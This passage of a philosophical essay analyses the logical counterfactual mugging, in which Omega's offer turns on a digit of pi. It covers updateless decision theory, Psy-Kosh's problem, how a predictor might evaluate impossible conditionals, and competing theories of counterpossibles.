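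The same reasoning applies to the mugging if Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" could then be either the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If it gives each a probability of one half, and the simulation cares about the real agent's money, paying is again worth $4,950. Hearing "tails" is then an observation about where the agent is, even if there is only one world.

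Unlike the symmetrical game, this argument treats the coin and the digit differently. A simulated agent cannot discover by thinking that the coin really landed heads. But if Omega tells a simulated agent that an odd digit is even, the agent can calculate the digit and find that this is false, unless Omega has also tampered with the calculation. An agent that trusts its calculation and finds that Omega told the truth can therefore conclude that it is real. Such an agent has a reason to pay when Omega uses the coin and refuse when it uses the digit, as Nesov first recommended in 2012, and this reason does not depend on which branches exist.

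### A digit chosen at random

Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8, or the next one, which is 5, and then plays the mugging as before. The agent may know both digits. The paying policy loses $100 if the coin selects the 8 and gains $10,000 if it selects the 5, so its expected value is again $4,950. Neither branch contains false arithmetic, and when Omega announces that it is using the 10,000th digit, the agent learns how the coin landed.

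A participant in the 2012 discussion proposed a version in which the coin decides whether Omega checks for an odd or an even millionth digit. Someone who accepts the case for paying in the ordinary mugging should also pay here, and the participant was willing to do so even if the mathematical fact were as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. Paying because of an obvious truth then seems less strange, since the agent is paying because of the toss that gave that truth its role in the game.

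Another participant imagined a version without a coin, in which Omega looks at the 10¹⁰th digit and rewards the agent if it is 0, 2 or 5. Omega chose those numbers because people have ten fingers, and decided whether to reward or punish based on the letters in the words "reward" and "punish". The reply was that if the agent could verify this story, it should treat the reward as having a probability of 0.3, even if Omega had used the 10th digit, which anyone can look up. On this view, it matters only whether Omega's reasons for setting up the game were related to the digit's value.

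A defender of Nesov's distinction can accept all of this. If Omega could have chosen another digit, there are consistent branches in which it did, so the request is a locating observation and the agent should pay. The distinction matters only when Omega's choice of digit is fixed. To construct such a case, someone suggested an agent that cares about a single world program in which Omega is hard-coded to use the millionth digit. The participant who had asked about Omega's reasons then asked where this program came from. If another Omega wrote it, the same question about motives arises, and if it represents the laws of physics, it is a very poor model of what those laws are usually like.

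In practice, the agent may not be able to tell whether the choice of digit was fixed. Let r be its prior probability that Omega in effect chose the digit at random, and suppose that otherwise the digit is fixed and even, with no weight on the impossible branch. The paying policy is then worth

r × 4,950 − (1 − r) × 100

which is positive whenever r is above about 2%. With Nesov's payoffs, even an agent that gives impossible branches no weight at all should refuse only if it is about 98% sure that the digit was fixed.

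A more ambitious proposal treats even a fixed digit as one of many. An agent that has not calculated the 1,253,725,569th digit of pi can group that digit with all the others it knows equally little about. About half of those are even, so the agent can assign a probability of one half to the digit being even without referring to worlds where mathematics is different. But once the agent has calculated the digit, it no longer belongs to the group, and there is no obvious reason to keep using the group's average.

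### A coin in a deterministic universe

In a deterministic universe, the result of a coin toss follows from the laws of nature and the initial conditions, much as a digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. A powerful enough computer could work out the result before Omega tossed the coin. The coin then looks like a logical coin that needs a longer calculation.

*What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that the problem thought to be peculiar to logical uncertainty also arises for a coin that someone has tossed and hidden. Suppose the coin landed tails, and a person who hasn't seen it gives heads a probability of one half. "Heads" is then false, and in classical logic a false statement implies everything, including that the person will win $1 billion. A bet on the coin would then be worth at least $500 million, which is absurd.

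But someone who hasn't seen the coin can't derive the $1 billion from "heads", because the derivation needs the fact that the coin landed tails. For the digit, arithmetic provides everything the derivation needs. The comparison therefore works best for people who have neither looked at the coin nor calculated the digit, and for them the two uncertainties may well be alike. Nesov's distinction concerns what they should do after they have looked or calculated.

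The best defence of the distinction is that a world with the same laws but a slightly different beginning, in which the coin lands heads, is consistent even if it is not real. No consistent world has a different 10,000th digit of pi. From the toss, the agent learns which of the possible beginnings its world had. This does not depend on quantum randomness. As a participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out, agents of limited ability in a deterministic universe would still see what looked very much like random noise.

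This defence works only if the agent gives weight to more than one set of initial conditions. In Dai's theory, the world is a program. If the agent's prior contains a single program with the initial conditions written into it, the result of the toss is part of that program's output, and an agent with enough time could calculate it as it would calculate a digit of pi. If the prior contains many programs with different initial conditions, the agent learns from the same toss which of them it is in. Whether the toss reveals a mathematical fact or the agent's location therefore depends on the agent's prior. "What exists" then means little more than "what the agent's prior includes", and someone who wants to pay in the pi mugging can ask why a prior should not also include the possibility that the digit is odd.

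### Psy-Kosh's problem

The mugging puts the reward in a branch that the agent's observations have ruled out completely. A problem named after the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict when the observations only make a branch unlikely. As *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* presents it, ten people who want to help a charity sit in separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. Heads makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and tails makes nine of them deciders. Each person learns only their own status, and the deciders then say "yea" or "nay". The charity receives:

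| | Heads (1 decider) | Tails (9 deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says "nay" | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $550, so the group should plan to say "nay", which earns the charity $700. But a person is nine times as likely to become a decider after tails as after heads, so someone who learns they are a decider should be 90% confident of tails. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910.

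The question in the post is what is wrong with the second calculation, and saying that updateless decision theory favours the first does not count as an answer. Several commenters thought that the 90% probability was correct but that the deciders had used it wrongly. After tails, nine people make the decision together, so each is responsible for only a ninth of the result. Dividing the money this way makes "yea" worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = $110 to a decider and "nay" worth 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = $140, which agrees with the original plan.

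Another commenter's variation helps show when updating is harmless. An outside observer opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and then makes the choice for everyone. The observer should say "yea" on finding a decider and "nay" otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = $805, more than the $700 from always saying "nay". The information is useful because the observer makes the choice whether or not the person is a decider. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the non-deciders would have drawn the opposite conclusion, but they have no say.

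*SUDT* calls a larger version of this problem the "probably counterfactual mugging". Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, it asks all of them to choose between H and T, and on tails, it asks one of them at random. Omega destroys the world unless everyone chooses H after heads, or the one person chooses T after tails. If everyone's policy is to choose T, the world has a 99.9% chance of surviving. Yet anyone whom Omega asks should conclude that the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, and if they all act on this by choosing H, the world's chance of surviving is only 0.1%. They should choose T for the sake of worlds that their evidence makes very improbable, just as an agent in the mugging pays for the sake of a world that its evidence excludes.

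A LessWrong post of July 2026 makes the connection in the other direction, by turning counterfactual mugging into Psy-Kosh's problem. In its version, accepting Omega's offer costs $1 on heads and earns $5 on tails, and only an agent that sees heads gets to choose. Now suppose ten identical copies of the agent share a bank account. Omega gives green marbles to nine of them on heads and to one on tails, and makes a single offer to those with marbles. Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = $2. A copy that holds a marble should be 90% confident of heads, so by its estimate accepting is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.40.

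As Omega gives marbles to a larger share of the copies on heads and a smaller share on tails, the updated value falls towards −$1, while the value before the toss remains $2. The original mugging is the limit in which nobody has a marble on tails. Someone who accepts the offer when a copy with a marble is 99.9% confident of heads, but refuses in the mugging, needs to explain why the last 0.1% changes their decision.

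If an agent exists, or has a decision to make, in only some worlds, finding itself in one of them is therefore not a sufficient reason to disregard the others. Its policy may still affect what happens in them, through other people who decide as it does or through Omega's prediction. The agent also has to care about those effects. A commenter on *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* compared the mugging to a game between two strangers indifferent to each other's welfare. A coin decides which of them must choose whether to give up $100 so that the other can receive $10,000. Before the toss, each would gain by agreeing to pay, but afterwards the one who is asked has no selfish reason to do so. The July 2026 post likewise acknowledges that a simulated agent need not care about the real one, but answers that a rational agent would modify itself so that its identical versions cared about one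 another.

The step from Psy-Kosh's problem to the mugging is less smooth if a digit of pi replaces the coin and the copies can calculate it. Suppose Omega gives marbles to nine copies if the digit is even and to one if it is odd, and accepting costs $1 if the digit is even and earns $5 if it is odd. The copies can then choose a policy of accepting only when the digit is odd. With equal weights on the two parities, this policy is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = $2.50, which is better than accepting whatever the digit is. It works for any number of copies, as long as at least one has a marble when the digit is odd. In the mugging, no copy has a marble when the digit is odd, and Omega pays the $5 only if the agent would have accepted on an even digit. An agent that calculates the digit and refuses when it is even now gets nothing on either parity, so the value of its policy drops abruptly from $2.50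 to 0.

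## Is there a fact about what you would do if a digit of pi were different?

Omega gives the $10,000 only if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid on an even digit, so Omega must evaluate a case that cannot arise. The agent has the same difficulty when the digit is even and Omega asks for $100, because the reward lies in a branch where the digit is odd. A participant in the 2012 discussion under Slepnev's post noticed that each parity looks equally impossible given the other, and thought that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it. Dai thought the paperclip and staples version was easier to state, because it doesn't require saying how Omega makes predictions and leaves it to the solution to work out what the staples maximizer would think of the paperclip maximizer in the even branch.

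If Omega uses a coin, it can run the agent's program on the input "the coin landed tails" and see what the program outputs. Commenters proposed several ways to get an equally definite answer for a digit of pi. These methods do not all give the same answer, and whether the agent should pay depends on which one Omega uses.

### Editing the agent's program

Nesov's own proposal, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, leaves pi as it is and changes the agent. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so that Omega is deciding whether to hand out the reward. Suppose the agent's program has a procedure Pi(n) that calculates the nth digit, and that its whole strategy is one line:

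```
if (Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")
```

With n = 10,001 the test comes out true, so the program pays if Omega simply runs it. But Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. It therefore performs what Nesov calls surgery, replacing the result of the test with "false", and runs what is left:

```
if (false) then Give("$100")
```

This program never pays, so the agent gets no reward. A program that pays regardless of the test result would have earned the $10,000. Nesov sees the coin version as the same operation, in which Omega replaces the agent's record of how the coin fell.

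One reader asked what Omega would do with a program that pays if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that the surgery introduces no contradictions. Omega deletes Pi(10,000) and writes 7 in its place, rather than making Pi(10,000) return 7. The result is a different but valid program, and there is an ordinary fact about what it does.

It is harder to decide which part of the program to replace. The result of a coin toss enters the program at one identifiable point, but the parity of a digit may not. Nesov concedes that obfuscated machine code could calculate the parity without a separate expression for it, but answers that the problem determines the right part to replace, which is whatever the agent uses to settle the question Omega is asking about.

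Dai tested this by asking how Omega would work out what the agent would do if 1 were even. A program relies on facts about 1 almost everywhere, so there is no single line to edit. Nesov agreed that the surgery would be hard and far from intuitive, but trusted that the method would extend to this case.

Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who does long multiplication in decimal writes 8 in the units column and 3 in the tens column, and gets 38. A machine that works in binary multiplies 1101 by 11 one bit at a time. It never uses the product 3 × 3, so it still gets 39. Nesov replied by asking "Which 3*3?", since you have to locate the fact in a particular system before you can vary it. This position is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on how a program is written. Two agents that would do the same thing in every possible situation could fare differently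 with Omega because one calculates in binary.

Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent with a given source code would do if the 10,001st digit were even. Omega's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on the details of its code. An agent that knew this code and expected a large enough reward would rewrite its program so that Omega's procedure gave the favorable answer. Dai added that if such problems are allowed, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent, because an agent using any algorithm could meet an Omega that makes the agent want to change it.

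Dai later suggested a reading of the surgery that doesn't require an impossible world. Suppose Omega predicts by editing the agent's program and running it. When an agent's calculation returns "even", either the digit is even, or it is odd and the agent is the edited copy. If the agent treats these as equally likely, and the copy cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth $4,950, the same as in the coin version, where the agent might be Omega's simulation.

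Dai observed that someone can accept this and still believe that a logical truth could not have been otherwise. It also undermines the argument for giving the other branch zero weight, which assumes an agent that is certain of the digit because it has calculated it. An agent that might be an edited copy cannot rely on its own calculation, however carefully it checks, because Omega could have edited the checks too.

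In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defends functional decision theory in a related way. The theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, tells an agent to do whatever would turn out best if its decision algorithm were to recommend it. A mathematical function could not have had a different output, so the theory seems to require supposing something impossible. However, "the agent's algorithm" can also mean whichever algorithm the agent happens to run, and the agent could have run a different one. Kocurek thinks this looser reading suits most people, who do not know what algorithm they run. But an artificial agent that can read its own source code may be certain of its algorithm, and would then still have to suppose something impossible.

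An edit or a fault could change the result of the agent's digit test, but nothing could change the digit itself. Omega can therefore use Nesov's surgery to examine a possible case, but in that case the agent only acts as if the digit were even.

### False reports and honest calculations

Dai proposed a simpler method, in which Omega tells the agent that the digit is even and watches what it does. As with the coin, there is an objective fact about what the agent would do, because Omega only has to run the agent's unaltered source code on a given input. Omega can do this even when the digit is odd and the statement is therefore false.

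A participant in the 2012 discussion thought this was the only way to make the problem well defined. If the agent verifies the digit before it decides, the question "would you have paid if you had verified that it was even?" refers to nothing, because verifying an odd digit would have shown that it was odd. If the agent does not verify it, Omega can lie. One could instead ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own mental faculties, much as in Dai's reading of the surgery.

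Agents that do verify the digit can exploit a prediction of this kind. In the exchange with Nesov that led to the 2009 post, Dai considered an agent that calculates the digit itself and pays only if it is the favourable one. In the version with an odd and an even digit, this agent pays only if the digit is odd. Suppose Omega predicts the agent by simulating it. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent calculates this and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, Omega asks the real agent for $100, but the agent calculates that the digit is even and refuses. Dai saw no reason not to follow this policy, since the agent wins either way.

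Nesov replied that Omega is asking what the agent would do if the digit were even, not what it will do in reality, and that Dai's agent would refuse. Nesov and Dai were describing different predictors, and the table gives the agent's gains in dollars under each.

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd, Omega edits the test | Digit is odd, Omega only says "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | −100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
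| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

If the agent gives the two parities equal weight and Omega edits the test, the three policies are worth $4,950, $0 and $0, so the agent should pay whenever asked. If Omega only says "even" and lets the agent calculate, they are worth $4,950, $0 and $5,000, so the agent should refuse if it finds the digit is even. Calculating is then worth $50 more than paying whenever asked, because it saves the agent $100 on an even digit, which has half the weight.

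An agent can have good reason to keep its $100 without accepting that the other branch has zero value. Dai's agent gives the odd digit a weight of one half and still refuses, because refusing doesn't reduce what it receives if the digit is odd. The weight affects the choice only if Omega's method makes the reward depend on the agent paying after its own calculation has come out even. Another commenter said more generally that one may ignore Omega's internal workings when a quantum coin decides the outcome, but not when a logical coin does.

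An agent can follow the policy of calculating only if it can finish the calculation, including inside Omega's simulation. An agent that must take Omega's word for the digit responds to "the digit is even" the same way whether or not it is true. For such an agent, false reports work as they do in the coin mugging, and with equal weights it should pay.

### The shorter proof

A third method compares the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, in ordinary logic one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a false assumption. A participant in the 2012 discussion suggested that Omega should go by the statement with the shorter proof, a rule already in use for agents that reason about their own possible actions.

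Suppose an agent pays whenever asked, and it takes 1,000 steps to prove this from its program. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even requires calculating the digit to show that it is odd, then using the fact that "the digit is even" is false. If that takes a million steps, Omega predicts that the agent pays. Omega makes the opposite prediction for Nesov's one-line program. If the digit is assumed to be even, it follows immediately that the test fails and the program does not pay, whereas proving that it pays requires calculating the digit. In these cases the rule gives the same answers as the surgery, and Omega does not have to find the digit test in the code.

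Another participant objected that the rule penalizes agents when the digit's parity is easy to prove. If 50 steps are enough to show that the digit is odd, Omega can prove either conditional in little more than 50 steps. The proof that the agent pays is then no longer the shorter one, and the agent may miss the reward even though it pays whenever asked. It could avoid this only by making its willingness to pay even easier to prove, which may be impossible.

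One reply accepted this consequence and suggested that a logical coin is perhaps supposed to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If Omega's coin were as simple as whether 1 equals 1, an agent would have worked out the result in advance and never committed itself to paying, so it is unclear that an updateless agent should pay either. This view gives a reason to treat a distant digit of pi differently from the parity of 0, but the difference is one of degree and depends on the agent.

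The rule also depends on which axioms an agent starts with. A further comment noted that a theorem takes no steps to prove if it is added to the axioms, so agents that know different theorems will differ on which conditionals are natural. An agent that has just calculated the digit could add the result to its axioms. Both conditionals would then have very short proofs, and the rule would stop being useful to the agent when it has to decide whether to pay.

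Some such restriction is necessary because an agent that trusts every conditional it can prove may choose badly. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) examine a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof in standard arithmetic that some action leads to the outcome, and picks the first action for which it finds one. They apply it to a program that can output High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but in fact always outputs Low. One can prove in arithmetic that the program does not output Med, and therefore also that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure tries Med before High, it reports that Med is best.

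The procedure avoids this mistake when it is deciding for itself. If arithmetic could prove that the procedure does not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then take either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another that really does lead to the best outcome. But this only works for suppositions about the agent's own choice. A digit of pi stays odd whatever the agent does, so Omega cannot protect its predictions in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method suitable for decision theory that evaluates such conditionals, and were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

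### Is every such conditional true?

Philosophers have debated these conditionals mostly without reference to predictors. They call "if A were so, B would be so" a counterpossible when A, its antecedent, could not be true, as in a logical counterfactual about pi. On the standard account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a conditional is true if B holds in all the possible worlds where A holds that are most like the actual one. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. French (2024), in *Reflection*, gives the pair "If Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised" and "If Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised". Since nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses, the standard account makes both true.

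Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. On this view, an agent that has a policy of paying and finds that the digit is even can truly say both "if the digit had been odd, I would have gained $10,000" and "if the digit had been odd, I would have lost $100". Lewis, whom Kocurek quotes in *Counterpossibles*, shrugged off such results: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

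Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues from simple assumptions about what conditionals mean that all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true. The truth of "if A were so, B would be so" should depend only on the possible worlds where A is true and on whether B is true there. If A is true in no possible world, B makes no difference, so all conditionals with impossible antecedents must have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" should always be true, so they are all true. A shorter argument begins with the principle that if A could not hold without B, then A would not hold without B. If A is impossible, it could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is.

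Williamson denies that this makes counterpossibles uninformative. Someone who is unsure whether Plato was Socrates can learn from "if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5" that he could not have been. Williamson thinks we mistake true counterpossibles for false ones, just as "every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false to anyone who has not studied logic, although it is true because there are no golden mountains. We normally treat "if A, B" and "if A, not B" as incompatible, so we reject one once we accept the other. This habit is reliable when A is possible but misleads us when A is impossible.

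Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, doubts that we have quite this habit. Williamson also holds that something is necessary if it would be so whatever else were so. To judge by this test that the 10,000th digit of pi is necessarily even, we would have to accept that it would be even under every supposition, including that it is odd. But if we suppose that it is odd, we accept "it is odd" and, by the habit, reject "it is even". We could therefore never judge any mathematical truth to be necessary by this test, yet we plainly do judge some to be necessary.

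Torza's solution is that we avoid contradictions only under consistent suppositions. Someone who supposes that a figure is a round square will accept both that it is round and that it is square. So a person can accept opposite conditionals about an impossible case without reasoning badly, and this is compatible with vacuism. But it does not help an agent choose, because an agent that accepts both "I would have gained" and "I would have lost" still has no single number for its calculation.

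### Worlds where the impossible happens

Critics of vacuism think some counterpossibles are false. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, points out that people reason well about theories that cannot be true. Set theorists disagree about which axioms are correct, and if mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would follow if the other were right, without concluding that everything would. Nolan thinks we can allow for this kind of reasoning and keep classical logic.

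Kocurek's survey reports Matthias Jenny's argument that mathematics needs false counterpossibles. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But computability theorists study which other problems an algorithm could solve if given the answers to this halting problem. Jenny interprets this as asking what would be decidable if the halting problem were. Some problems would be decidable and others would not, so the theory would lose its content if all such conditionals were true.

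A well-known example of Nolan's concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, use it against vacuism. It seems plainly false that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared. To let such conditionals be false, Berto and colleagues add impossible worlds to the standard account. An impossible world is a representation of how things would be if something impossible were true. "And", "or" and "not" behave classically at possible worlds, but at impossible worlds the model assigns true or false to each sentence directly, with no rules connecting them. A conditional is true if its consequent, the "would" part, holds in all the relevant worlds where the antecedent holds, and these may now include impossible ones. An argument is valid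 if it preserves truth at every possible world, so the logic remains classical.

The model can easily represent the mugging. Suppose the digit is even in the actual world, and the only relevant world with an odd digit is one where Omega gives a paying agent $10,000. Then "If the digit had been odd, I would have gained $10,000" is true, and "I would have lost $100" is false. But the model also contains worlds with an odd digit where Omega pays nothing, and others where the agent gains $10,000 and also loses $100. The semantics is compatible with the answer assumed in Nesov's problem, but provides no reason to treat the world where Omega keeps its promise as the relevant one.

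Berto and colleagues say that context determines what to hold fixed, as it does in ordinary counterfactuals. In an example from Lewis, one can say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether one holds fixed the weapons of the Korean War or those of Caesar's time. In the mugging, the natural context is the one Omega sets up. One keeps Omega's honesty, its rule for paying and the agent's policy, and changes the digit and whatever arithmetic has to change with it.

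Williamson has an argument that one cannot stop there. Suppose someone gives 11 as the answer to 5 + 7. It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would still have been wrong. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind lead to 0 = 1. Someone with 0 right answers would therefore have 1, and the answer would have been right. One can do the same with pi. Suppose the 10,000th digit, which is 8, were 9. Then

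8 = 9

0 = 1 (subtracting 8)

0 = 10,100 (multiplying by 10,100)

−100 = 10,000 (subtracting 100)

and losing $100 would be the same as gaining $10,000.

Berto and colleagues reply that this keeps all the other rules of arithmetic in place, and someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has already given up ordinary addition. In a mathematical proof, we keep the rules so that we can derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. Elsewhere there is usually no reason to keep them. This is a fair answer, but it means the agent cannot safely calculate in the branch where the digit is odd. The agent has to stop applying arithmetic before it derives −100 = 10,000, yet it needs some arithmetic to compare a gain of $10,000 with a loss of $100.

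Formally, the drawback is that a standard rule fails. Under this rule, if B logically implies C, then "if A were so, B would be so" implies "if A were so, C would be so". Berto and colleagues give up the rule for impossible antecedents because it would let any contradiction lead to any other. They can keep it for possible antecedents if they also assume that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. Williamson objects that such a theory gives up a simple and strong logic to handle rare cases, and he doubts that speakers could have learned such an odd conditional.

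The assumption that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones is disputed, and it matters for an agent with a calculator. Kocurek describes David Vander Laan's example of a computer program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional "if the program were to print this, arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But a hardware fault could also make the program print it, and if possible worlds are always closer, we have to judge the conditional by the worlds with a faulty computer, where it comes out true. In the same way, "if my calculator had shown an odd digit" could take the agent to a possible world with a broken calculator, where the digit is still even and Omega still wants its $100. To get to a branch with a reward, the agent has to hold fixed that its calculator works and let the digit of pi change.

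Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, sympathizes with the critics of vacuism but finds a fault in the usual version of their semantics, which defines an impossible world as a logically inconsistent set of sentences that is also complete, meaning that it contains each sentence or its negation. Bjerring's main example supposes that intuitionistic logic is correct. This rival to classical logic does not accept that every statement is either true or not true, but it treats "and" in the ordinary way. So it should be true that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" held, then A and B would each hold.

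This is true only if the closest world where the supposition holds contains both A and B. Bjerring proves that any complete and inconsistent set contains at least one elementary blunder, such as a sentence together with its negation, or "C and D" together with "not C". The semantics therefore also implies that if intuitionistic logic were correct, that blunder would occur, although intuitionistic logic forbids it. If two worlds with different blunders are equally close, neither blunder holds in both worlds, so the semantics no longer implies that either particular blunder would occur. But it also doesn't imply that they would be absent, although it should.

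Bjerring thinks impossible worlds could avoid the problem by leaving some sentences unsettled or by obeying a nonclassical logic. The argument is about logical impossibilities, and Bjerring leaves open whether complete worlds could handle mathematical ones. A different digit of pi may count as either kind. One can calculate the digit in finitely many steps from the axioms of arithmetic, so a world that keeps all those axioms but has a different digit is logically inconsistent and may face Bjerring's problem. A world with a different digit that obeys classical logic has to drop an axiom, and the mugging scenario gives no basis for choosing which. If worlds can leave sentences unsettled, they might not settle how much Omega pays.

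### What the branch is worth on each view

An agent comparing policies needs a utility for each policy in each branch, including the branch where the digit is odd. Under vacuism, every claim about a policy's utility in that branch is true, just as every such claim follows in classical logic from a false statement of the digit's parity. Vacuism therefore leaves the branch's value undetermined, not zero. A vacuist who wants to ignore the branch needs another reason to give it zero weight, such as that there is no such possible world to care about.

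Kocurek also mentions the opposite view, that almost all counterpossibles are false. This view gives no better support to the claim that the branch has no value, because if all conditionals about an odd digit are false, then so is "if the digit had been odd, my gain would have been zero".

Critics of vacuism can say that the reward would have been $10,000, which makes the utility definite but does not by itself give a reason to pay. Someone can believe that Omega would have paid on an odd digit and still give the odd digit no weight, just as someone can know what a lottery ticket would have won and know that it lost. To calculate an expected value, the agent also needs weights for the impossible branches, which requires a way to spread probability over contradictory theories. Kocurek adds that there is no established method for finding out which counterpossibles are true, though there are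 methods for discovering causes.

Kocurek surveys the arguments between vacuists and their critics, finds them inconclusive, and describes a compromise that seems to fit the mugging well. Suppose a detective knows that either Jones or Smith committed a crime, and then discovers that Smith was abroad. Asked why she brought in both, she says "if it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith". This is true as a report of what her earlier evidence supported, but false as a claim about what Smith would have done. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be false when read as claims about evidence, but are all trivially true when read as claims about how the world would have been.

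An agent that has calculated the digit can still say, in the detective's sense, that it would have gained $10,000 if the digit had been odd. Before the calculation, it could not rule out an odd digit, and what it knew about Omega implied that an odd digit would bring the reward. This claim does not require an impossible world, but it describes evidence that the agent no longer has.

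## Would an agent that did not yet know the digit want its later self to pay?

An agent that has not calculated the digit cannot rule out that it is odd. If it can settle now what its later self will do when Omega asks for $100, it has good reason to make its later self pay. This is the main argument against giving the impossible branch zero weight. Slepnev put it to Dai in a chat, posted it in the 2012 discussion of Dai's bargaining problem, and restated it in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*

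### Writing a successor

The argument has six steps:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Precommitting is like writing a successor, a program that will make the later decision.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will face the pi mugging. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
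4. The AI has to settle only one bit of P, which is whether P pays if Omega asks.
5. Settling that bit is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that makes bets on digits of pi should therefore pay in the pi mugging, even if it can already calculate the digit.

If the AI thinks odd and even digits are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950. It should accept as long as it gives an odd digit a probability above 100/10,100 (just under 1%).

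As far as the AI can tell, the digit may well be odd, in which case the $10,000 is real money, so it can want P to pay without valuing a branch that it knows to be impossible. P, however, will know the digit. If it is even, Slepnev points out, Omega's request will look to P like a request to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. P will still pay, because it was built to. But an AI that acquires the computing power itself instead of writing P will refuse if it gives the odd branch zero weight after calculating the digit. Before the calculation, it would have given up anything less than $4,950 to prevent that refusal.

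Slepnev concluded that the AI's initial uncertainty about mathematics should be "frozen" into its utility function, so that the AI would keep its original weights on the branches even after proving some of them impossible. Slepnev found this startling and looked for a way to avoid it. One possibility was that agents should not represent logical uncertainty as probabilities at all, in which case the comparison with a bet would not apply. But such an agent would need some other reason to stake $100 against $10,000 on a digit it cannot calculate, and turning down that bet seems foolish.

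### Can the successor make use of the digit?

Nesov objected to the fourth step by suggesting a policy that depends on the digit, in which the AI tells P to calculate the digit and act on the result. Slepnev at first thought this defeated the argument, but later decided it did not.

The conditional instructions turn out to add nothing, as Tyrrell's observation about Omega's request implies. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega rewards P only if P would have paid after finding an even digit. The AI's gains in dollars are then:

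| Instruction to P | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the digit is | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only if the digit is even | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | 0 | 0 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so "pay only if the digit is even" has the same effect as "pay if asked", and "pay only if the digit is odd" has the same effect as "never pay". The four instructions therefore reduce to Slepnev's one bit, which is whether to pay when asked.

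If Omega instead only tells a copy of P that the digit is even and lets the copy calculate, the best instruction is again to pay only if the digit is odd, and the AI and P agree.

Nesov conceded that there was only one bit and said that it should be set to refuse. For P, this repeats the zero-value claim. It is much harder to defend as advice to the AI, because the AI does not know the digit when it sets the bit, and refusing means giving up a bet worth $4,950. Nesov's reply to the first step is better, because agents that coordinate in the present can use knowledge that was not available for a precommitment. That gives P a reason to depart from the AI's wishes, but the AI still has those wishes.

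The comparison with a bet has another weakness, which a commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* showed by writing the game as a program. Omega predicts by searching for a proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. If Omega can also prove that the digit is odd, it can prove this conditional about any agent, since a false assumption implies everything, and so it will also reward agents that refuse to pay. The AI cannot rule this out because, as the commenter observed, an agent too weak to prove what the digit is will also be too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate.

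Let q be the AI's probability that Omega could prove an odd digit to be odd. Refusing is then worth

½ × q × 10,000 = 5,000q

and paying is still worth $4,950, so the AI should write a payer unless q is above 99%. Another participant thought that experience, or the assumptions on which cryptography relies, could make an agent reasonably confident that a given digit is hard. With Nesov's payoffs, it would not need much confidence.

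### Why the disagreement matters

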